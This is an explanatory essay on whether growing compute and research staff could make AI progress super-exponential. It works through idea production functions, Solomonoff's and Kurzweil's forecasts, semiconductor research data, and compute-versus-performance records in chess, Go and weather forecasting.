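# Do More Computing Power and More Researchers Make AI Progress Super-Exponential?

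## The claim and the arithmetic of two growing inputs

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) draws on two measurable inputs, computing power and research staff, and both have grown fast. Computing power here means the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train models, which means fitting them to data, and to run experiments. Research staff are the people who look for better designs, data and training methods.

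A common claim about AI is that growth in computing power and growth in the number of researchers reinforce each other, so progress keeps getting faster. More computing power lets researchers test more ideas, more researchers find ways to get more out of each chip, and better AI systems bring in money for more of both. Lately, AI systems also do some of the research.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the rapid technological change that advanced AI might bring, quantifies the claim. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has risen about 4.5x a year since 2010 in notable frontier models. Algorithmic efficiency has risen about 3x a year, which means developers need less training compute each year to reach the same performance. Effective compute, the product of the two, has risen more than 10x a year. An informal estimate by the AI developer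 Anthropic adds another 3x for improvements made after the main training run, bringing the total to more than 30x a year. The paper also estimates that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI labour rivals human labour, the combined total therefore has to grow much faster than before.

The figures for effective compute are very large, but they don't show that its growth rate is rising. A quantity that grows tenfold every year is growing at a constant rate. For progress to be super-exponential, the growth factor has to increase from year to year.

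### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. It need not be fast, as in everyday speech; a savings account at 2% grows exponentially. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing stopped it. No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit must set in before that date.

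The table gives an example of each shape. In all three the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Months taken by | Exponential | Super-exponential (growth rate doubles every year) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd doubling | 12 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 3rd doubling | 12 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 4th doubling | 12 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 5th doubling | 12 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| First 10 together | 120 | 42 | 40 |
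| First 100 together | 1,200 | 80 | 41 |
| All of them together | no finite total | no finite total | 41 |

In the middle column, n doublings take log₂(n + 1) years, which grows without limit as n increases, so the curve is finite at every date. The doubling times in the hyperbolic column add up to only 41 months, so the curve reaches infinity at that point. Over the first five doublings, in which the quantity grows 32-fold, the doubling times in the two accelerating columns never differ by more than a month and a half. A short or noisy record can therefore show that progress sped up without showing whether the curve is heading for infinity.

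### Multiplying two exponentials

Suppose that computing grows 4x a year and the number of researchers 2x. The example is not far from life: Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates of 2–3x a year for staff at the leading AI laboratories in 2023–2025 and about 3.3x a year for AI chips. Suppose also that the result depends on the product of the two inputs, with a weight of one half on each, so that 1% more of either brings about half a per cent more of the result. (Economists call such a weight an elasticity.)

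After one year the result has grown by a factor of √4 × √2, or about 2.8. After two years it has grown by a factor of √16 × √4, or 8, which is another 2.8x in the second year. It keeps growing 2.8x every year, doubling every eight months, because multiplying two quantities adds their growth rates, and the sum of two constant rates is constant. Larger weights make the growth rate higher but still constant. With a full weight of one on each input, the result grows 8x every year. So the inputs can "compound" in the ordinary sense, each making the other more useful, without the growth rate rising.

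Other ways of combining the inputs do change the growth rate for a time. If a researcher and a unit of computing can fully replace each other, the inputs are added instead of multiplied. Starting from equal amounts, the total grows 3x in the first year, 3.3x in the second and 3.6x in the third, and its growth rate approaches 4x, the rate of the faster input. If each is of little use without the other, the scarcer one limits growth. With a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number, growth is 2.7x, 2.4x and 2.2x over the same three years and falls towards 2x. Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is above one in the first example and below one in the second.

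The labour argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on this kind of addition. It adds human and AI research labour together, so the growth rate of the total rises from the slow human rate to the fast AI rate. This acceleration would be real and possibly very sharp, but it would end once AI labour dwarfed human labour. The total would then grow at the AI rate, and if that rate is steady, growth would be exponential again. Further acceleration would require another mechanism.

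### The idea production function

So far the result has been a direct product of the inputs. Research does not quite work that way, because discoveries pile up, and what earlier researchers found changes the work of later ones. Economists who study growth describe this with an idea production function, an equation for the rate of new discoveries:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, for example algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it per unit of time. R is research effort: people, computing for experiments and, lately, AI systems. (A constant usually stands in front; a suitable choice of units makes it equal to one.)

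The exponent λ (lambda) measures the effect of more effort at a given moment. Doubling the effort doubles the discoveries if λ = 1, but less than doubles them if λ is below 1, because people duplicate each other's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to fit this equation to data, cites a pooled analysis of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

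The exponent β (beta) describes how existing knowledge affects further progress. At β = 0, a fixed research effort improves the technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. Proportional improvements get harder to find as the technology advances if β is above zero, and easier if it is below zero.

Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one for the percentage growth rate of the technology, g_A:

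g_A = R^λ / A^β

The growth rate rises as more effort increases the top of the fraction, and falls as the easier discoveries run out and the bottom increases. The shape of the curve depends on whether the top or the bottom grows faster.

### Growing effort, with ideas that get harder to find

Let β be above zero and let effort grow at a constant rate g_R. The top of the fraction then grows at the rate λ·g_R and the bottom at β·g_A. If the top grows faster, g_A rises, but a higher g_A makes the bottom grow faster too, and it catches up. If the bottom grows faster, g_A falls until the two are level. Either way the system settles where λ·g_R = β·g_A, which means

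g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

So exponentially growing effort yields exponential progress, but no faster. Charles Jones proposed this version in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) because earlier models predicted that growth rates would rise as the amount of research grew, and the records of industrialised economies did not show this. In his version, g_A, the technology's percentage growth rate, keeps falling if effort stays constant, so keeping it steady takes an ever larger research force.

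In this model, a permanent rise in the growth rate of effort accelerates the technology's growth only temporarily. Suppose λ = β = 1 and effort has long grown 1.41x a year, so the technology has too. If effort then starts growing 2x a year, the technology's pace rises from 1.41x a year to 1.59x after one year, 1.74x after two and 1.85x after three, and levels off just under 2x. An observer with three years of data would correctly see super-exponential growth, but would be wrong to extrapolate the acceleration, because the model contains no source of further acceleration.

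A one-off jump in effort has an even smaller long-run effect. Growth speeds up temporarily, then returns to its old rate, leaving the technology on a higher path. With λ/β = 1, doubling effort eventually makes the technology twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

### Growing effort, with ideas that get no harder to find

At β = 0 the denominator drops out and g_A = R^λ. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model corresponds to this case with λ = 1. Constant research effort then produces a constant percentage improvement indefinitely. If effort grows, the growth rate rises too, and if effort grows exponentially, so does the growth rate. The middle column of the table shows this case with effort doubling every year.

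Here two exponentially growing inputs would make progress super-exponential, so this case is the most favourable reading of the common claim. In *Growth*, a short review of the competing models, Jones (1998) objected that research and population both grew through the twentieth century while growth rates did not rise with them. Growth before 1900 looks different. Jones notes that Michael Kremer found the Romer-style prediction consistent with evidence reaching back to one million BC. But Kremer also found that evidence consistent with Jones's own model, so it doesn't distinguish between the two models.

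β = 0 is also a knife-edge. A value of 0.1 is enough to bring the steady state back, although the approach to it can be slow and the final growth rate, at ten times λ·g_R, very high. Over a few years such a case could pass for Romer's.

### Technology that supplies the effort

In both cases above, R grows for outside reasons, such as hiring and budgets. Now let the technology do the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. Ray Solomonoff and Ray Kurzweil each built a model of computing around a loop of this kind. With R = A the growth rate becomes

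g_A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A grows, because each advance increases the difficulty of the next one more than it increases the effort. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is larger than β, each advance raises the growth rate, and growth is hyperbolic.

If λ − β = 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, about 1.41, so the next one takes 12/1.41 = 8.5 months. The ones after that take 6, 4.2 and 3 months. These times form a geometric series that sums to 12/(1 − 0.707), about 41 months. The result is sensitive to λ − β. With λ − β = 0.1, the doublings take 12, 11.2, 10.4 and 9.7 months, and the series sums to almost 15 years. Ordinary measurement error could hide such a gradual change in doubling time.

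The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In the equation, though, the outcome depends on λ and β. If a machine takes over all the research, its progress feeds back into further progress, but that feedback can either lead to an explosion or fizzle out.

Whether growth becomes hyperbolic also depends on how much of the research effort AI can supply. Suppose research effort is the product of thinking and experimental computing, each with an exponent of one half, and AI takes over only the thinking. If the stock of computing stays fixed, hyperbolic growth now requires λ to exceed 2β. Suppose instead that λ = β and computing grows 4x a year. With a constant number of human researchers doing the thinking, AI would improve 2x a year. If AI does the thinking, its improvement settles at 4x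 a year. The feedback doubles the growth rate, but growth remains exponential.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) reaches the same kind of result for a whole economy in which capital and labour produce ideas together. More productive research capital generates more ideas, which raise output and investment, and the added investment leads to still more ideas. Because the model assumes diminishing returns to the research inputs, growth settles at a steady, permanently higher rate.

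A different assumption removes that brake. In the model of *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), output grows hyperbolically when the returns to research and the returns to all inputs that an economy can accumulate, such as machines, add up to more than one. The paper takes returns to research of about 0.32 from the empirical literature, so the returns to accumulable inputs would need to be just over 0.68. They could plausibly be close to one if AI counts as labour that investors can buy. Both models are mathematically correct, but they make different assumptions about which inputs can grow without limit, and algebra can't show which assumption is right.

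### Where super-exponential progress could come from

The cases leave three routes to super-exponential progress, and each would leave its own trace in a historical record.

AI progress may accelerate because its inputs grow at increasing rates. If computing power grows 2x a year in one decade and 4x a year in the next, progress accelerates even if it is simply the product of computing power and the number of researchers. This acceleration comes from budgets and factories, and it stops when they can't grow any faster. In the historical data, an input's growth rate would rise before or along with the growth rate of progress.

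Knowledge may not get harder to find, which would mean β is at or near zero. The technology's percentage growth rate would then rise with the size of the research effort. This is the easiest of the three possibilities to check over a long period. If effort has multiplied while the growth rate has stayed flat, β is well above zero, unless λ is so close to zero that extra effort hardly matters.

Results may also feed back into research strongly enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that would keep speeding up with no further growth in people or computing, and their 2026 model extends the condition λ > β to several feedback loops at once. Seeing people, computing and results all speed up together cannot establish that this is happening, because the faster growth in people and computing could account for all of the speed-up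 in results. Evidence for it has to show how much the AI systems themselves add to the research.

### Returns to research

The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, appears in every case. If it is 0.5, research effort that grows 10% a year improves the technology by about 5% a year. When the technology supplies all of its own research effort, growth is hyperbolic if the ratio exceeds one.

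The ratio is convenient because nobody has to measure λ or β separately. Rearranging the steady-state result gives

λ/β = g_A / g_R

which is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort behind it. Two figures from a historical record are enough.

This shortcut assumes steady growth, and that assumption matters most when the question is about acceleration. In the example where the growth of effort switched from 1.41x to 2x a year, the true ratio was one throughout. Dividing the growth rates just after the switch gives one half, and the estimate rises to one only as the transition ends. Erdil and colleagues tested the shortcut against fuller statistical methods and concluded that the answers can differ by a factor of three or more in realistic conditions. They still consider it a decent default for rough calculations.

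Effort is also hard to measure. Someone who studies a piece of software can count the programmers who work on it or everyone in the wider field. In a young field, the number of programmers on the project grows much faster because it starts near zero, so using it lowers the estimated returns. Leaving out an input raises them. A study that counts researchers but ignores their growing stock of computing for experiments attributes all of the progress to the researchers. Spending is an imperfect measure too, because part of a doubled budget may go to higher salaries.

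Erdil and colleagues put the returns for computer vision (automated image recognition) between 0.8 and 2.4, with a central estimate of 1.4. For linear programming, a standard optimisation method, the range is 0.25 to 3.1. Each estimate rests on a single observation of growth, and both ranges extend below and above the threshold of one. For productivity in the whole US economy, the same researchers could not statistically rule out that their measure of research input had no effect. A ratio of 1.4 from such data is a reason to take the possibility of hyperbolic growth seriously, but a poor basis for predicting it.

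### The choice of scale

Everything above assumes that percentage growth in A is meaningful. That is reasonable when A measures a chip's memory or the cost of a computation, but much less clearly so when A measures "capability", where the choice of scale can determine the shape of the curve.

Five AI systems released a year apart might complete tasks that take a skilled person 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Measured in hours, their progress is exponential. If each doubling counts as one point, the same systems score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so their progress is linear and its percentage growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33% to 25%. If progress is measured by the share of questions they solve on a fixed test, it must eventually flatten out however much the systems improve, because that share can't pass 100%.

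Squaring a measure, or taking its square root, changes the speed of exponential growth but leaves it exponential. Taking the logarithm changes the shape of the curve. An exponential becomes a straight line, and a mildly super-exponential curve may become an ordinary exponential. But if a quantity would reach infinity in 41 months, so would its logarithm. The claim that capability would diverge at a finite date therefore depends less on the choice of scale than the claim that it grows faster than exponentially, though it is also a much stronger claim.

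Economists have had a version of this dispute. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, measured as percentage growth per researcher. It finds that research effort has risen steeply while productivity has dropped. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the study, accepts the result on that measure but asks "why should that be the benchmark?" The objection has some force. If a technology doubles every year while its research staff grows by 20%, each researcher's percentage contribution falls by about 17% a year, but the absolute contribution rises by about 67%. Percentage growth is still the right measure for questions about exponential growth, because exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate.

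When it is unclear whether to use a measure, its logarithm or its exponential, Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the version in which exponentially growing effort should eventually lead to exponential progress. This rule makes the equation usable, but a scale chosen to make past progress look exponential cannot be evidence that progress is exponential by nature. It can still show progress speeding up or slowing down relative to its earlier trend.

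Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many tests. A steady gain in index points therefore becomes a steady percentage gain in capability. A different measure of capability would change their estimate of how much capability responds to computing power, but not their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. That condition multiplies the gain in capability per unit of better algorithms by the gain in research per unit of capability, so the units of capability cancel.

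## Computer chips: more researchers, a steady rate of improvement

Computing hardware is a natural first case because people have measured its progress since the days of mechanical calculators and two early forecasts of super-exponential progress drew on it. The machine learning theorist Ray Solomonoff published one in 1985, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published the other in 2001. Both depend on the unstated assumption that ideas for better computers do not get harder to find. Records of chip research since 1971 make it possible to test that assumption.

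### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) considers a future machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in a few fields, including computer science. He estimates that at most several thousand people were advancing computer science, and that the cost of computing halved every four years or so. He argues that once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the research community will have doubled and the halving time will drop from four years to two.

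His model has two moving quantities. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community set at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set at 1 at the start. Then

dc/dt = s · x

d(ln x)/dt = k · c

Here s is yearly spending on research machines. At s = 1, a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. The constant k is 0.1733, which makes computing twice as cheap every four years if c stays at 1. Combining the equations gives

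dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + s

Because of the squared term, the community's percentage growth rate rises with its size, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive s. Solomonoff estimated that this would take 4.6 years for s = 1, 11.1 years for s = 0.1 and 21.5 years for s = 0.01. A budget a hundred times smaller delays the date by only 17 years, because money matters mainly at the beginning and most of the later growth comes from falling prices.

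To estimate dates, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to s = 0.1. His "infinity point" would then come 11 years later, around 2036, provided someone had written the software.

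Solomonoff did not expect a real infinity. He took it as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and estimated instead that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also recognized that the model's weakest assumption was that costs would keep falling. They had done so only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and for technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

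Another weakness of the price equation is that its right-hand side contains the number of researchers but not the level of the technology. In the idea production function, this means β = 0 and λ = 1, as in Romer's model, where ideas never get harder to find. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff went further and effectively put λ above one. He expected a machine n times as large to be far more than n times as productive, because the parts of one large machine share information much better than separate scientists do.

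### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, derived an accelerating curve without counting researchers at all. His variables are V, the computing power that a given sum buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, spending on computation. He set the derivation out more cleanly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005):

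1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Computers help people to learn how to build better ones, so knowledge grows in proportion to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.
3. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, which Kurzweil called a regular Moore's Law.
4. Spending also grows exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and multiplies the effect of each computer: dW/dt = c₂NV.
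5. Substituting gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil called the result a double exponential. It is super-exponential but finite at every date, like the middle column of the table of doubling times in the previous section. (The solution printed in 2001 has t² in the exponent, so its growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. The 2005 version corrects this.)

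His evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. He fitted a double exponential to the data and projected that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains together around 2049.

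Kurzweil considered step 1 conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. He also worked through stronger versions in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, but found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

The assumption about ideas enters at step 5, where the growth rate of W equals c₁c₂N and so depends only on spending. This is again β = 0, with money in place of researchers. With any β above zero, the double exponential growth would eventually slow to ordinary exponential growth, as in Jones's model.

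Kurzweil's own numbers conflict with the assumption that the growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to spending on computation. On his fitted curve, that growth rate rose 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, so spending would also have risen only 3.4-fold, or little more than 1% a year. His 2005 text puts spending at about a trillion dollars a year, which would imply roughly $300 billion a year in 1900. But Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that manufacturers made only 6,700 calculating machines in all of the 1890s. Spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, so if the growth rate did rise, it rose much less than the model requires.

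### Computing per dollar since 1850

Nordhaus also offers a check on the curve itself, using price and performance data he collected for 253 devices, from manual arithmetic and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. He estimated the cost of standard calculations on each. His growth rates are logarithmic (continuously compounded), so 69% a year means doubling every year.

The table shows his estimates converted to halving times for the cost of computing. The last column gives the doubling time that Kurzweil's fitted formula implies for the middle of each period.

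| Period | Yearly fall in cost, Nordhaus | Time for cost to halve | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years | 49 months in 1900, 28 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months | 21 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months | 18 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months | 16 months |
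| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months | 14 months |

Computing costs in Nordhaus's series fell faster over the long run, by 37% a year between 1945 and 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards. But the acceleration came in two jumps, one around the Second World War, when electronics replaced mechanical calculation, and one in the mid-1980s. Between the jumps, the rate of improvement fell for decades. A smooth curve fitted to a nearly flat stretch followed by a steep one has to bend upwards, so a good super-exponential fit over the whole century is little evidence that progress was accelerating within the electronic era. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

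The slow decade may also explain why Solomonoff was cautious about hardware. He wrote in 1985, after a decade in which computing costs had taken more than three years to halve, and he allowed forty years for them to fall a thousandfold. At the rate Nordhaus found for the following decade, a thousandfold fall would take a little over nine years.

Other measures give different growth rates. According to AI Impacts, the instructions per second that a dollar buys have grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, or 58% a year. Floating-point operations per dollar, the kind of arithmetic that AI training uses, have taken about 7.7 years to grow tenfold, or 35% a year. Nordhaus compared his index with a commercial test of personal computers for 1992–2002 and found growth of 62% a year in the index and 52% in the test. Differences of that size could hide a mild acceleration or create the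 appearance of one, but they are too small to do the same for the jumps of 1945 and 1985. He also timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The measured speed was close to his index's figure for the machine, so the index had not drifted far over more than a century of changing tasks.

Kurzweil's formula implies doubling times of less than a year from about 2015 on. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, a commentary on research productivity, instead describes a slowdown in the growth of computing power and attributes much of it to the growing research effort that Moore's law requires.

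### The effort behind Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year. A decade later he judged that the pace had slowed. From 1971 on, the number on computer processors doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues used this steady growth to test whether a constant research effort can sustain constant percentage growth.

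For the output, they used a growth rate of 35% a year for the whole of 1971–2014. This is also a logarithmic rate, equal to a factor of 1.41 each year. For the input, they gathered the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. They used patent records to estimate how much of each budget went to semiconductors, since some of the firms also researched other products.

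They then divided the spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of "effective researchers" the industry could have hired if it had spent the whole budget on salaries. Dividing by a general price index instead would be misleading, because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy. A laboratory with a constant staff would seem to expand every year, and its productivity would seem to fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

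By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, while the growth rate of chip density stayed roughly the same. This contradicts the assumption behind Solomonoff's and Kurzweil's forecasts that β = 0 and λ = 1. Under that assumption, 18 times the effort would have meant 18 times the growth rate, and chip density would have doubled about every 41 days by 2014 instead of every two years.

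The extra researchers still mattered a great deal. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold, and each doubling would by then have taken eight years. This calculation assumes λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the value that Bloom and colleagues derive for chips. The growing workforce prevented this slowdown but did not raise the growth rate.

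### Returns of about five

Dividing the 35% growth in density by the 6.8% growth in research effort gives returns to research of about 5. This estimate depends on whose research counts, and Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

| Research counted | Growth of effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
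| Narrow: each firm's budget weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad: whole budgets of specialised chip firms, half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

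Intel's figure is the least representative. The firm accounted for only 0.4% of semiconductor research in 1971, so its later growth partly reflects its rise within the industry. Even so, every estimate is well above one.

That is unusually high. The same study implies returns of about 0.3 for the whole American economy, between 0.1 and 0.2 for corn yields, and about 0.9 for the sales of listed companies. Looking only at chips would therefore give an overly optimistic estimate of the usual returns to research.

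If chips could supply all of the research effort themselves, in proportion to their density, growth would become hyperbolic when the ratio λ/β is above one. How quickly this happens also depends on the individual values of λ and β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the ratio is 5. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next three take 14, 8 and 4.5 months, and the whole series of doublings adds up to 56 months. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the ratio is still 5, but the series adds up to 99 months for the same first doubling.

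This fits with the steady growth in the historical record, because the effort came from companies hiring people and buying equipment, not from the chips themselves. Companies increased their effort by 6.8% a year while density grew by 35% a year. If effort had risen in step with density, it would have grown five times as fast from the start and then even faster.

Acceleration can sustain itself without full automation. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of all the feedback loops through which a technology affects its own improvement, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the sum exceeds one. With β = 0.2, existing chip technology contributes 0.8, though they describe the figure for semiconductors and other traditional industries as well below one. A further loop, from better chips to more research, would have to contribute just over 0.2. With λ = 1, each doubling of density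 would have to raise research effort by about 15%, with no extra hiring or spending.

Computers helped design chips during those decades, and Kurzweil cites computer-aided design as an example of his feedback loop. But the estimate of 0.2 already includes that benefit, because it comes from a period when designers had such tools. Faster versions of these tools were evidently not enough to make progress accelerate. The missing 0.2 would have to come from something new, such as AI systems that do work that previously required engineers.

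The calculation also assumes that more thinking can always speed up research. But chip research needs test production, and a denser design adds no research capacity until factories have made the chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that sceptics often raise such objections to an intelligence explosion, and examines a feedback loop in software alone. Returns of 5 leave some room for these obstacles. Suppose thinking and physical resources multiply each other, with weights that add up to one, and physical resources stay fixed. Growth still becomes hyperbolic if thinking has a weight above one fifth. If thinking can't make up for missing equipment even to that extent, the loop will stall whatever the historical ratio was.

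### What deflated spending can miss

Bloom and colleagues wanted to know whether research productivity had fallen. An error that overstates productivity is harmless for that purpose, because the true decline would be even steeper. It does matter when asking whether progress accelerates, because it makes the estimated returns to research too high.

One such error is leaving out help from other fields. If a discovery in materials science leads to a better chip, the improvement is counted as output, but the materials scientists' work isn't counted as effort. Another error is dividing the whole research budget by wages, as if all of it paid for people. Some of it pays for computers, and a dollar spent on them bought far more calculation in 2014 than in 1971. Suppose that computing had a weight of one tenth in chip research, and that the amount of computing a researcher's salary could buy grew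 by 35% a year. True effort would then have grown by about 10% a year instead of 6.8%, and the returns would be 3.4.

The assumed growth rate can also bias the result. Bloom and colleagues set the growth of density at 35% a year instead of measuring it year by year, and pointed out that a recent slowdown would only strengthen their conclusion. A slowdown would also lower the returns, to 3.7 if density grew by 25% a year.

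Some errors work in the opposite direction. If the data miss some of the research done in the early 1970s, effort seems to grow too fast and the returns look too low. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this problem by including once-prominent firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. The wage measure may cause a similar error. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so average graduate income would rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability, and effort would again seem to grow too fast. They got similar results using income per person in the whole economy instead of graduate pay. None of these corrections is likely to bring the returns down to one, because true effort would have to have grown as fast as density, about 3 million-fold in 43 years.

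Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object, like Equitable Growth, to using percentage growth as the benchmark. They calculate that researchers became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014 when productivity is measured in percentage gains, but 64,197 times more productive when it is measured in transistors added. Both results are compatible with the same β. At β = 0.2, a millionfold rise in density cuts the percentage gain per researcher about 16-fold, while the number of transistors each researcher adds rises about 63,000-fold. The choice of measure doesn't change the returns to research or the condition for acceleration.

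Guzey and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. They argue that a century earlier, the same study would have had to look at mechanical gears or relays, and could not have anticipated transistors. Kurzweil made a similar argument in 2001. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology behind the growth of computing, expected them to reach their limits by 2019, and thought three-dimensional circuits would replace them. In his view, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then leveling off, but computing stays on the same growth path because new technologies replace old ones.

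Bloom and colleagues considered this possibility for the economy as a whole, where new technologies keep replacing old ones. American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, yet productivity grew no faster at the end of that period than at the start. The evidence from computing is more favourable to Kurzweil. The switch to electronics in the 1940s raised the rate of improvement from almost nothing to around 45% a year, more than any expansion of research staff could explain if β = 0.2 and λ = 1. But Nordhaus's series shows no comparable jump when transistors later replaced vacuum tubes, so a new technology does not reliably raise the growth rate.

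## Chess, Go and weather forecasting: exponential computing for linear gains

Faster growth in computing power speeds up AI progress only if more computing power improves results. Some of the longest records of how computing power affects performance come from chess, Go and weather forecasting. In all three, each tenfold increase in computing power adds a roughly fixed amount to performance, so performance rises linearly when computing power grows exponentially.

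*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares computing power with performance in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) and oil exploration. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in playing strength. Across the five fields, computing power statistically explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement. These percentages measure how closely a fitted line follows the data, not how much of the improvement computing power caused.

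### Elo ratings and the straight line

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected result. If the stronger player is D points ahead, the expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 rating points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* cites ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. The best chess machine was rated 3558 in July 2020.

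A gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power is about 73 points per doubling. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about 1,000-fold in 20 years and the program gains 730 points. The next 20 years multiply computing power by another 1,000 and add another 730 points. If programmers contribute a further 20 points a year, strength rises faster but still linearly. The gains accelerate only if computing power grows at a rising rate, if each doubling adds more points than the last or if programmers find larger improvements every year.

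A traditional chess program needs exponentially more computing to search deeper because it examines its own possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those and so on, and the number of positions multiplies at every level. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper, so searching three levels deeper takes 216 times the speed. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program BELLE against each other that differed only in search depth. Each extra level added about 200 points to ratings between 1400 and 2000, and less to higher ratings.

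Weather forecasting has a similar problem. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells. Halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the model usually has to take time steps half as long, so the computation grows 16-fold. Small errors in the starting data multiply as the forecast runs forward, so each halving of the initial error extends a useful forecast by about the same length of time.

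Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone, the unit of handicap between players, each year for three decades. In tests of two programs in 2008, each doubling of computing added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. The record for splitting a large number into primes grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. Reducing a language model's error by a modest amount also requires multiplying the computing used, a relation researchers describe with scaling laws.

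### Two trends that rise together

Chess programmers improved their programs while computers got faster, so a regression, which fits a line to past data, can easily overstate the effect of faster computers. Suppose ratings rise by 50 points a year, half from faster machines and half from better programming, and computing doubles every two years. A regression of ratings on computing alone would fit the data almost perfectly and find a gain of 100 points per doubling, even though doubling computing by itself would add only 50.

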